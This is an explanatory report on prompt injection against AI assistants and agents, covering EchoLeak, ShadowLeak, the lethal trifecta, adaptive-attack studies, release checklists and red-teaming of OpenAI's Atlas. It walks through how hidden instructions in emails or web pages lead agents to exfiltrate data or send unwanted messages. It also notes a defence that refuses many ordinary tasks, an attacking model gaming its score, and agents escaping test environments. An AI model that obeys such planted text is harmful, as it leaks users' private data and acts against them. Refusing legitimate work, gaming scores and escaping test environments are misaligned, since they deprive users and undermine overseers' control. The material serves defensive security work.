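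Ravia generalises from EchoLeak by proposing the term "LLM scope violation" for cases where instructions in untrusted input make a model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. He argues that "prompt injection" is too broad to guide a defence, and compares it to "buffer overflow", an old family of software flaws. Engineers developed a specific protection against one branch of that family, stack overflows, after naming it separately. Aim Security had a commercial interest in a new category because it had built a product to guard against it. But the term is useful in a threat model because it describes a condition that a tester can look for, whatever the wording of the email.

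The entry below reconstructs the threat from the published accounts. The defences, test and owners are suggestions, and Microsoft's internal entry may look quite different.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Anyone who can email an employee; has no account and no inside access |
| Entry point | An email that the assistant retrieves while answering a question |
| System state | Outside email and internal data share one context, and the display software loads pictures automatically |
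| Asset | Everything in that context, including files, messages and earlier conversation |
| Route out | A request to an outside address that the model wrote |
| Failed assumption | The classifier would keep hostile instructions away from the model, and the output controls would stop any leak that followed |
| Defence | Keep outside email out of answers about internal matters; stop the display software from contacting addresses the model wrote |
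| Test | Plant an outside email and some marked data, ask ordinary questions, and watch the network for the marked data |
| Owner | The retrieval team for the first defence, the interface team for the second; the head of security approves both |

The system state should have its own line because the same email is harmless in a session that contains no private data. The owner matters because the weaknesses were in different parts of Microsoft's software. If the entry had gone only to the model team, they could have trained the model to resist such emails but might have had no authority over a Teams service.

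Little public information is available about how Microsoft fixed the flaw. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft began removing certain links and images from incoming outside content, and that its patches reportedly let customers restrict Copilot's use of outside communications. Microsoft appears to have kept Copilot running while it made these repairs in stages. Keeping it running was also a release decision, even though the product had launched long before, and the entry should record who made it.

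### Threat snapshots

A written entry describes what to test, but two testers may read it differently. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more exact format called a threat snapshot, which describes a single moment when an attacker's text reaches the model inside an agent.

A snapshot describes an agent's state and a threat to it. The state description covers what the agent does, how it reached this point, and the full context the model would normally receive. The threat description gives the type of attack, a function that inserts the attacker's text into the context, and a function that scores the result.

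In the paper's notation, the model *m* receives a context *Cₜ* at step *t* and returns an output *Oₜ* = *m*(*Cₜ*). The attacker inserts text *a* to create a poisoned context *Cₜᵖ*(*a*), and the model returns *Oₜᵖ*(*a*). The scoring function rates that output from 0 to 1 by how close it is to what the attacker wanted. Testers can do this without running the whole agent because the model keeps no memory between calls, so the saved context contains everything that affects its next output.

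For EchoLeak, the saved context would contain the employee's question, some internal documents and a slot for the outside email. The type would be an indirect attack aimed at data exfiltration (getting data out), and the score would depend on whether the answer included an address containing the private data.

The scoring function has to be specific. Bazinska and colleagues count an attacker as exploiting a vulnerability whenever the inserted text makes the output differ from normal, but almost any relevant email will change an answer. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) is stricter, treating an injection as a vulnerability only if it affects security, for instance by leaking data or causing an action the user did not intend.

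A snapshot defines the system state and the test much better than the worked entry does, but it has no fields for the failed assumption, the defence or the owner. It also stops at the model's output, because Bazinska and colleagues deliberately separate flaws in the model from flaws in the surrounding software. A snapshot of EchoLeak would therefore show whether Copilot wrote the dangerous address, but not whether the employee's browser requested it. A team that used only snapshots would have missed the faulty list of approved sites.

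Testing an attack with several steps requires a snapshot before each step. If an attacker wants an email assistant to search for a password and then send it to a stranger, the team can save one snapshot before the search and another before the message. The results show which step, if any, the model resists.

Snapshots are most useful when a developer replaces the model. Bazinska and colleagues built ten of them, each at three levels of defence, and compared 34 models using attacks from a crowdsourced collection of 194,331. Models that reasoned before answering tended to be more secure, but larger models did not. A team could not have predicted its product's security from the new model's size, so it would have had to run the test, although saved attacks serve only as a regression test.

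### Narrow and general repairs

A narrow repair for EchoLeak would make the filter recognise the missed kind of link and take the forwarding service off the approved list. Any company should do this at once, because it stops a known attack and engineers can test it in minutes. A general repair would cover every way in which untrusted content can lead to data leaving. Microsoft lists four main routes:

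- **Pictures**, which the user's browser requests automatically.
- **Links**, which work only if the user clicks.
- **Tools**, such as one that can write to a public website.
- **Covert channels**, in which an attacker learns something by observing whether the assistant used a tool at all.

Microsoft says that when someone reports a problem, it fixes the whole class of problem, including variants. Its example is a leak through pictures, reported by the researcher Johann Rehberger. Microsoft blocked that method and then took similar steps against others, such as certain untrusted links. This is the right policy, but EchoLeak worked through a picture and a link-like address even though Microsoft had controls on both.

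Microsoft also distinguishes between probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. It prefers deterministic defences where they are possible. The classifier that missed the EchoLeak email was probabilistic. The link filter and the list of approved sites were fixed rules, but they failed because they were incomplete. Both would have passed a checklist that required only that a defence be deterministic. The checklist also needs to require the team to state which cases the rule covers and how they know there are no others.

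Google, in a passage quoted by the security company Checkmarx, says that its Gemini assistant does not display pictures from outside addresses, so EchoLeak's method does not apply to it. A reviewer can verify a simple rule like this more easily than a long list of approved sites, but the rule closes only one of Microsoft's four routes.

ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, shows that a check written for EchoLeak may do little to protect another product. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how hidden instructions in an email told the agent to find sensitive data in the user's Gmail inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The agent made the request from the provider's servers, so the user's browser didn't have to load a picture, and monitoring by the user's company might not have detected the request. Researchers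 reported the flaw in June 2025, the month EchoLeak became public, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. If OpenAI had added only "the browser blocks outside pictures" to its checklist after EchoLeak, Deep Research would have passed.

Microsoft's own products continued to have similar flaws. GCVE (2025) records a command injection flaw in Word Copilot, published that October. Another flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot followed in March 2026, which STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) lists with a severity of 7.1 and no known exploitation. Its one-sentence official description is the same as EchoLeak's, though this attack required some action by the user. From descriptions this brief, another company's security team could learn that the risk remained, but not whether an earlier repair was incomplete or the attacker had found an unrelated route, nor which check to add.

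Reddy and Gujral compare eight defences with the steps of the EchoLeak attack to work out which would have stopped it. They expect strict limits on outside addresses, a controlled proxy for pictures, and human approval to prevent the final leak. They expect three others to fail at that point: labelling outside text, using only internal sources by default, and monitoring outgoing data. Although one sentence in the study mentions "our tests", they state elsewhere that they ran no experiments, so these findings are based on reasoning alone.

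The comparison also contradicts their discussion, where they write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if the assistant never uses email from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects. The discussion is more convincing, because a model can't follow instructions in an email it never receives. But this defence requires the system to recognise outside content reliably, even when a colleague forwards it or pastes it into a document, so there is good reason to protect both the model's input and its output, as the worked entry does.

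### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Five days after EchoLeak became public, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can use the untrusted content to make the agent find the private data and send it out. Designers can check for this combination before anyone finds a specific attack route, and removing any one of the three capabilities prevents this kind of attack.

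Willison says vendors almost always respond to such attacks by blocking the route by which stolen data leaves. That protects their own products, but users increasingly connect tools from different suppliers to one agent, and no single supplier is responsible for the combination. He also distrusts products that claim to detect 95% of attacks. He calls that rate a failing grade in web security, and an attacker can keep sending emails until one gets through.

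An email assistant can easily have all three capabilities. Access to the inbox gives it both private data and untrusted content, since anyone can write to the user. Permission to send replies gives it a way to send information out.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which credits Willison's idea as an inspiration, allows an unsupervised agent to have at most two of three similar properties in a session. Meta applies the rule to an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which receives a spam message telling it to forward the contents of the inbox. The table lists Meta's three ways of preventing this, along with drawbacks added by this report.

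| Property restricted | How Email-Bot would work | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | It reads email only from trusted senders, such as close friends | It ignores most new contacts, and a friend's account may be hacked |
| Private data or sensitive systems | It runs without real private data, for example in a test environment | It cannot manage anyone's actual inbox |
| Changing things or communicating externally | It sends email only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | The user has to do some of the work |

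For most people the last design would be the most useful, because the assistant can still read and summarise everything.

The two rules give different answers for an assistant that can read and delete email but can't send anything out. It lacks Willison's trifecta because it has no way to leak what it reads. It has all three properties in Meta's rule, because deleting a message counts as changing something, so it needs supervision. Meta's rule is the better guide here, since an attacker could email the assistant an instruction to delete every unpaid invoice. Willison's rule is narrower because it covers only data theft.

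Either rule can fail if a reviewer applies it only to an agent's list of tools. Copilot had no tool for sending email on its own, so a reviewer might have concluded that it could not communicate externally and approved it. But the display software communicated externally when it loaded an image. Willison counts loading an image, or offering a link for the user to click, as external communication. A reviewer should therefore include every network request that the model's output can cause, whichever software makes it.

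### Agents that need all three

One objection to these rules is that they exclude much of what people want agents to do. Bowley, in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, argues that few people appreciate how far the trifecta restricts the use of agents. A customer service agent, for example, has to read a stranger's complaint, look up their order and write back. Meta partly accepts the objection, admitting that some popular uses will not fit its rule easily, such as an agent working in the background where asking for human approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

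Human approval is the simplest defence. In Outlook, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to approve the text and send it, which gives them a chance to notice a strange recipient or a paragraph that doesn't belong. Approval works less well when requests are frequent, and Meta itself warns that a user may confirm one blindly. Approval for emails alone would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the data left while Copilot was displaying an answer.

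A designer can also separate the component that reads untrusted text from the one that can access private data. Suppose an assistant arranges meetings with people outside the company. One model reads the stranger's email and may return only a date, a time and a duration. Ordinary software checks the format of the result and passes it to a second component, which has access to the calendar but not the email. The stranger can still propose a misleading time, but can't pass the second component an instruction to search the calendar for confidential meetings. This design makes the assistant less flexible. It could not handle a request such as "do whatever this customer asks", because the customer's words would have to reach the component with access to private data.

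Separation can also happen over time. In Meta's example, an agent starts with internet access but no access to sensitive internal systems, then permanently loses its ability to communicate externally before it opens those systems. It may still carry a hostile instruction from a website, but it can no longer send anything out.

Limited permissions reduce the damage if the other measures fail. Microsoft advises developers to give agents as few privileges as possible, grant them only when needed, and remove them after each use. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) adds that a valid credential does not by itself establish which actions an agent may take. An assistant logged in as a finance director might be able to open every payroll file, but it doesn't need them to summarise the morning's email. If it can open only that morning's messages, a successful attack exposes only those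 messages. That exposure may still be serious, so limited permissions are a weak defence on their own.

These replies keep an agent useful by restricting one of its three capabilities when the combination would be dangerous. They don't show that an agent can safely have all three at once. The objection still holds for jobs that can't be divided this way, and the company then has to supervise the agent, accept the risk or leave the job to a person.

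### An illustrative checklist

The six checks below are release conditions for an email assistant, based on the EchoLeak entry and the two design rules. They are illustrative, not Microsoft's own list.

| Check | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| 1. Outside email stays out of answers about internal matters | With hostile emails planted in a test mailbox, the retrieval logs show none of them in the context unless the tester asked for that email |
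| 2. The display software does not contact addresses written by the model | Testers give it answers containing every supported form of link and picture; the network log shows no outside request, and outside links are not clickable |
| 3. Approved services do not forward data | Testers ask every service on the approved list to fetch a page from a test server, and the server receives no request |
| 4. The assistant sends nothing without approval | The mail server rejects any message without a matching approval, and the approval screen shows the recipient and full text |
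| 5. The team knows how often injection succeeds | Testers who know the defences attack this version; the success rate, per attempt, is below a limit set in advance, and a named person accepts the remaining risk |
| 6. Staff can trace a leak | An engineer who did not plan the exercise uses the logs to find the email behind a simulated leak within one working day |

Checks 2 and 3 would have exposed the gaps that let EchoLeak send data out, without anyone having to trick the model. The testers write the worst possible answer themselves and give it directly to the display software, so the result doesn't depend on whether the model happens to produce that answer during the test. This also makes the checks easy to repeat whenever someone changes the interface or adds a site to the approved list.

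In check 1, testers look at the retrieval logs because the answer can be misleading. The EchoLeak email contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so a tester who looked for the email among the cited sources would not have found it. Check 6 exists for the same reason, since a company that cannot connect a leak to the email that caused it will struggle to tell whether anyone has exploited a flaw.

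The checks would be too strict for some products. A sales assistant may have to combine a customer's email with internal prices to be useful, so it would fail check 1. Its developers could replace that check with a narrower one, such as allowing the assistant to retrieve only the price list and that customer's own records. They should record this as a change to the threat model and have someone approve it, because the assistant now relies more on the controls on what data can leave.

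### What a pass means

Five of these checks have a definite answer. Check 5 depends on a rate and a limit, and engineering is unlikely to turn it into a yes-or-no question because prompt injection differs from SQL injection, as David C of the NCSC described in December 2025. A reviewer can confirm that software parameterises every database query, but a language model has no equivalent safeguard to inspect.

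David C sees training, labelling and detection as attempts to impose a distinction that isn't inherent in the technology. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated the way SQL injection can be. His judgement is about current language models and doesn't rule out that a future design could do better. Microsoft broadly agrees about current models. It calls indirect injection an inherent risk and says that detecting it with certainty is still an open research problem.

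Microsoft has also published a method called FIDES, which it says can prevent indirect injection deterministically by controlling how information flows through an agent. The guarantee comes from controls around the model, where David C also thinks designers should put their effort, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to.

A checklist line reading "prompt injection: pass" would therefore be misleading, even if every test attack failed. Some risk would remain, so the person signing the line should know what an attacker could do if an attack succeeded. For the email assistant, checks 1 to 4 largely determine how much harm a successful attack could do. If the assistant fails check 4 and can email anyone without approval, even a 1% success rate might be too high.

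The checks with definite answers also have limits. A pass on check 2 covers only the forms of link that the testers knew about, and none of the six checks would reliably catch a covert channel. In Microsoft's example, an attacker learns a single bit of information from whether the assistant used a tool. A company might reasonably accept that leak for restaurant bookings but not for a pending merger.

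David C fears that companies will learn this slowly. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but by his account attacks peaked only around 2010, after many websites depended on databases without protecting them. Default settings improved only after a decade of breaches. Developers could eventually build the SQL fix into standard tools, so a new website was protected even if its builders had never heard of the attack. Prompt injection has no comparable fix, so each team has to decide what its own assistant may read and do, and decide again whenever either changes.

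## 2025: Why tests against known attacks were not enough

A regression test can show that a stored attack, in its original wording, no longer works on the current version of a product. A language model can respond differently to the same input, so testers should run each stored attack many times. Even then, they don't learn whether a variant of the attack would work. The test gives the same result whether the engineers fixed the underlying weakness or the model only learned to recognise that particular attack.

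Two papers from 2025 measured how badly tests against known attacks can mislead. Google DeepMind released the first, on its Gemini models, in May. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions released the second in October. Seven people worked on both, so the second isn't fully independent confirmation of the first, but it covers defences from many other groups.

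### How Google DeepMind attacked Gemini

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant that could use email or a calendar. Each test conversation contained private information, such as a passport number. The user then asked for a summary of an email or a meeting invitation, and the retrieved text contained the attacker's instruction, or "trigger". The attack counted as a success only if the model called a function that would send the private information to the attacker.

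For each scenario they wrote 2,000 synthetic conversations and kept some back for the final measurement. The attack success rate was the share of these unseen conversations in which a single trigger stole the data. This measure suits the threat because a real attacker may send one email to thousands of people without knowing what is in their inboxes.

Three automated methods wrote the triggers by proposing one, measuring how close the model came to obeying it, and revising it. Against Gemini 2.0 without defences, at least one method exceeded a 70% success rate in every scenario, and a highly successful trigger cost less than $10 to develop. The researchers left out the further guardrails in the public version of Gemini, so these rates are for the model alone.

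Shi and colleagues then added eight defences, one at a time, and attacked each in two ways. In the fixed attack, they replayed triggers developed against the undefended model. In the adaptive attack, they used the automated methods to develop new triggers with the defence in place. The adaptive attack did at least as well as the fixed one in 16 of the 24 combinations of defence and method, and worse in the other eight. They suspect that the defended model gave the attack software poor feedback while remaining vulnerable. A failed adaptive attack may therefore only mean that the search was weak, so testers have good reason to run the old attacks as well.

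### What adversarial training changed

Google DeepMind also trained Gemini 2.5 on thousands of successful triggers, each paired with a response that ignored the trigger and did what the user had asked. This is called adversarial training. The training examples included the email function but not the calendar function, so the calendar results show how well the training worked on an unfamiliar tool.

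| Attack method | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, which branches out from promising triggers | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic, in which one model writes and another criticises | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search, which adds random-looking text | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The fall averaged 47 percentage points but varied widely. Training almost eliminated the attack that used random-looking text, but in the calendar scenario it barely affected TAP, which writes ordinary sentences. The two models also differed in general ability, so the training may not explain the whole change.

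Before running these attacks, Shi and colleagues tried a fixed set of 1,799 prompts with triggers developed against Gemini 2.0. The prompts succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The researchers write that without the adaptive attacks, they would have overestimated the new model's robustness. The 18% and the 94.6% come from different scenarios, so they are not directly comparable. But a release team with only the fixed test would have seen a fivefold drop in the attack success rate and had no sign that one cheap method still worked almost every time.

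The training helped more when combined with another defence. Adding a warning after the retrieved text, which told the model not to reveal private information, reduced TAP's success in the calendar scenario from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning, TAP's success against Gemini 2.0 was 10.8%. However, the warning could also stop the assistant from sharing private information when the user wants it to, for example when sending a passport number to a travel agent.

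Shi and colleagues say that adversarial training did not noticeably harm the model's other abilities, citing a public leaderboard score that matched those of other top models. The score is reasonable evidence of general quality, but a leaderboard of this kind might not show whether an assistant had become reluctant to act on legitimate emails.

### Twelve defences under stronger attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applied adaptive attacks to 12 existing defences. Ten mainly targeted prompt injection, and the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly targeted jailbreaks.

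| Type of defence | How it works | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds markers, reminders or protective wording to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | At least 95% |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering | Uses a separate detector to block suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% for PIGuard, at least 90% for the others |
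| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | 95% for MELON; Data Sentinel failed in every case |

The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero. For MetaSecAlign, the reported rate was 2% on a fixed set of attacks, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time in the same setting. Attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked.

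Nasr and colleagues used three kinds of automated attack, choosing whichever seemed likely to work against each defence. Gradient methods use the target model's internal calculations to find changes to the text that make the attack more likely to succeed. In reinforcement learning, an attacking model receives a reward for getting closer to its goal and improves with practice. Search methods use a language model to rewrite earlier attempts and keep the most promising. The researchers' contribution was to adapt these existing ideas to each defence and allow enough attempts.

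The figures in the table are mostly for the weaker models in the study. The search succeeded less often against GPT-5 Mini, at 47% with Spotlighting and 75% with no defence. This difference seems inconsistent with the researchers' conclusion that prompting defences offered no improvement, although they also say that results varied a lot between runs of the search.

Even with no added defence, GPT-5 Mini would have passed a checklist that required a score of zero on AgentDojo's standard attack. AgentDojo is a public test set in which agents use simulated tools such as email and chat. Its standard attack succeeded against the undefended model 0% of the time, while the search succeeded 75% of the time.

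More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 queries per scenario. This comparison favours the humans, because many people worked on each scenario and the search had only one run. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

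Most submissions failed, but participants beat every challenge in the competition, including one in which Spotlighting protected GPT-5 Mini and fewer than 1% of submissions worked. A team could accurately report the result as "under 1%" if it counted submissions or "100%" if it counted scenarios.

Although Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignored the resources an attack would need, the successful searches used few queries. The median number before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. The tests may still have given attackers too much, because the search had access to each detector's confidence, which an outsider often can't see. The researchers also accept that detectors can still block unsophisticated attacks.

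The study also left out "plan-then-execute" defences, such as CaMeL, in which the agent decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues skipped them because the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The results are therefore evidence against relying on a model or detector to recognise an attack, but not against limiting what a misled agent can do, as the Rule of Two and the checks written for EchoLeak try to do. Nasr and colleagues warn, however, that plan-then-execute designs suit only some tasks.

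### When the agent has to act on what it reads

An agent that fixes its plan in advance can't do a job such as "follow the instructions in the setup file". Wang and colleagues call such jobs context-dependent, because the right action depends on something the agent learns along the way. They reviewed 41 papers on defences and judged that the defences in 34 of them could not support these jobs. The five main test sets for prompt injection included no context-dependent jobs, so a defence could score well by making the agent ignore everything it read, and its score would not reflect how much work the agent could no longer do.

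Their own test set, AgentPI, has five kinds of context-dependent task, each with a matching attack. Suppose a user asks an email assistant to pay a supplier's latest invoice. A crude attack makes the assistant use a different tool, perhaps to forward the inbox. A subtler one lets the assistant use the payment tool, as the user wanted, but substitutes the attacker's account number. Other attacks fake a fact that a decision depends on, such as whether a client has signed, or distort a price comparison.

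Wang and colleagues tested eight defences. Two, Progent and MELON, reduced the crude attack almost to zero, but against the subtler attacks neither did much better than no defence. Both defences check whether the assistant may take an action, and paying an invoice was allowed. The assistant would need to check the account number against a record that the email's author can't change. A stricter rule about tools wouldn't help.

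Progent also lowered the agent's usefulness score to below 0.3 out of 1 when there was no attack. It ran faster than the undefended agent, but only because it refused so many tasks early. Another defence, Task Shield, took about three times as long as the undefended agent.

All of these results are for one inexpensive model, GPT-4o-mini, so the exact rates probably don't apply to 2026 products. The gap in the defences depends less on the model, because a rule that permits payments will permit a payment to the wrong person however capable the model is.

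### The arithmetic of a release decision

If each of *k* independent attempts at an attack succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 1% and the attacker makes 100 attempts, this is about 63%.

A tester doesn't know an attack's true success rate, *p*. If none of *n* independent trials succeeds, the usual 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which (1 − *p*)^*n* equals 5%. For large *n* this is roughly 3/*n*, so 300 trials without a success are compatible with a success rate of about 1%.

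Together, the two formulas show that a product could pass 300 trials without a failure and still give an attacker with 100 attempts a 63% chance of success. To get that chance below 5%, *p* would have to be about 0.05%, and showing this would take roughly 5,800 trials without a failure.

Both formulas assume independence, which is rare in real attacks. The first formula sometimes overstates the danger. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong attack in a test by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. Independence would predict about 38% within ten and 99% within 100. The actual rates were lower probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, if an attack always worked in five scenarios out of 100 and never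 in the rest, its success rate would stay at 5% regardless of the number of attempts.

An adaptive attacker creates the opposite error, because it uses each failure to improve the next attempt. The standard attack on the undefended GPT-5 Mini had a measured success rate of 0%, so the first formula would give 0% for any number of attempts, but the adaptive search reached 75%.

An attacker with their own account can also practise on their own mailbox thousands of times and send the victim only the email that worked. A company that sets *k* to the number of suspicious emails each employee receives will therefore badly underestimate the attacker. It would do better to give testers a realistic number of practice attempts and measure how often they succeed.

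The second formula also covers only the kinds of attack in the test. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes an outside firm's test of Auto Mode, a setting in which Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code runs commands without asking the user each time. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. If the 720 trials were independent, the upper bound on the true rate would be about 0.4%. If repeated runs of a scenario tend to end the same way, the test has effectively only about 72 trials, and the bound is closer to 4%.

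Then the researcher Johann Rehberger tried an attack of his own, which succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample. This doesn't contradict the firm's result, because his attack was not among its scenarios. He built a website where the agent's sensible responses to an error led it to run his code, though he never told it to do anything harmful. A threat model that defines the attack as "hidden instructions" would have missed this one, and so would any test based on that definition.

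### What the system cards report

Developers publish some of their results in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 separated its results by the kind of product under attack, the number of attempts, and whether safeguards were on. The table compares results for several versions of Claude Opus, using figures from Anthropic for Opus 4.5, VentureBeat for Opus 4.6 and 4.8, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* for Opus 5.

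| Model | Surface | What the figure counts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, late 2025 | Browser | Share of attacks, by an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% without safeguards, 1.4% with improved ones |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Coding | Success across 200 attempts | 0% without safeguards |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Graphical interface | Success on the first attempt | 17.8% without safeguards |
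| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Graphical interface | Success by the 200th attempt | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Browser | Share of attempts | 31.5% without safeguards, 0.5% with them |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | Browser | Success across 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | Gray Swan's general test | Success within 15 attempts | 2.0% |

A model's vulnerability depends heavily on where it is used. The attacks on Opus 4.6 never worked in a constrained coding environment, but usually worked, given enough attempts, when the model operated a graphical interface. A company using the model for both jobs would need to make a separate release decision for each. Safeguards nearly eliminated successful attacks on the Opus 4.8 browser agent but left the graphical interface vulnerable more than half the time.

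Opus 5 seems to be a real improvement on Opus 4.8, which had a rate of 5.5% on Gray Swan's test under the same limit of 15 attempts. Anthropic says the largest gains in its tests of agent safety were in resistance to prompt injection, across coding, computer use and browser use. But even if the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of what users encounter, zero successful attacks would still be consistent with a success rate of up to about 2.3%. Rehberger's attack on Claude Code a month later is a good reason to doubt that a near-zero score means the problem is solved.

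Some of the numbers can't be compared. In the browser rows, attacks on Opus without safeguards succeeded four times as often in May 2026 as in late 2025, more likely because the test was harder than because the model had become easier to attack. VentureBeat reports that, within the May results, the rate fell with each generation, from 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8. Per-attempt rates also can't be compared with per-scenario rates.

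OpenAI's figures need even more care. Its April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services, and gave a robustness score, for which higher is better. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol 99.99% for direct injection and 97.13% for indirect injection in October 2026. The second score implies that about 2.9% of the indirect attacks succeeded. Comparing this with the 2.0% for Opus 5 doesn't show which model is safer, because the two companies' figures come from different tests.

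Buyers can compare models more fairly when one organisation attacks them all in the same way. Gray Swan launched a public tracker that does this in late 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, with Claude models close behind. The worst result was 94.3%, for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself and controls the conclusions, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* also reports. These results can help a buyer choose between Nemotron and either Gemini model, but the difference between the two Gemini models is too small to guide a purchase.

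Even a shared test is not enough on its own. PromptArmor, a security vendor, claims that *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of longer business tasks, has the highest success rates against leading models and is the only known benchmark with any success against Gemini 4 Carbon. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Gray Swan's 2.5%. Security vendors have an interest in high attack rates and developers in low ones, so a company should also test its own product with its own tools and permissions.

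### What a sound release test contains

One of the six checks for the email assistant in the previous section required the team to know how often injection succeeds. A useful answer needs four parts.

The team replays every stored attack many times, both those that have worked on the product and public ones. Any success is a clear reason to delay the release, but a run with no successes is weaker evidence of robustness every year. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had already saturated commonly used robustness tests, so those tests could no longer distinguish a good model from a better one.

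In fresh adaptive attacks, people and software attack the version being released with its safeguards on, knowing how the defences work. Automated attackers can try more attacks between releases, but people still find weaknesses that software misses. OpenAI built an automated attacker for its Atlas browser and later trained GPT-Red to find weaknesses before wider deployment. The team should also run the attacks with the safeguards off, to learn how much the system depends on them. Someone has to check reported successes by hand, because Nasr and colleagues found that an attacking model could raise its score just by repeating a phrase.

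Before the test, the team writes down an attacker budget, which covers what the attacker knows, what feedback they get, and how many practice and live attempts they can make. Anthropic, for example, set a limit of 100 attempts per browser environment. Without a budget, a team can lower the measured attack success rate by stopping early. The team should report the rate at several points, such as 1, 10 and 100 attempts, because the formula can't reliably fill in the missing values.

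To measure lost usefulness, the team gives the assistant ordinary work, with no attack, and compares the results with and without the defences. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, adding the Protect AI detector to Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced its usefulness score from 74% to 39%. The work should include context-dependent tasks, such as paying an invoice, because otherwise a defence that refuses all such tasks could still score well. The team should also record delays, since users may switch off a defence that makes the assistant three times slower.

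The checklist entry could then read, with invented numbers: "We tested version 4.2 with its defences on. We ran each stored attack 20 times, and none succeeded. Testers who knew the defences and had 1,000 practice attempts per scenario succeeded in 3 of 60. The assistant completed 88% of ordinary tasks, compared with 91% without the defences." The person deciding on the release still has to look at the three scenarios where testers succeeded. If the attacker could only spoil a summary, the company might accept the risk. If one of them ended with a payment to a stranger, the assistant should launch without the payment tool.

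## Late 2025–2026: Finding and fixing new attacks after launch

When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, the company's head of security said its precautions included extensive red teaming, training that rewarded the model for ignoring malicious instructions, and systems to detect and block attacks (Fortune, 2025). Outside researchers soon showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc or a clipboard link could still manipulate an AI browser's agent (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*).

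Outsiders keep devising attacks that the release tests did not cover, so developers now continue to attack their own products after launch and fix them while customers are using them.

### How OpenAI attacks its own browser

In agent mode, Atlas reads web pages and can click and type as the user would. On 22 December 2025, two months after Atlas launched, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) announced a security update and explained how the company had found the attacks that prompted it.

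OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections. Reinforcement learning suits multi-step attacks because the result, such as whether the agent sent an email or made a payment, may be known only at the end.

The attacker model can test an attack in a simulator before committing to it. The simulator runs the browser agent as if it had come across the injected text, then returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses the record to improve the text and tries again. Outsiders can't see the agent's private reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker should be able to find weaknesses before they do. The simulator has to be sealed off from real systems, and developers had to strengthen their test environments in 2026 after agents reached other companies' systems.

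In OpenAI's example, the attacker plants an email in the user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, accepts the instructions as genuine and sends the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

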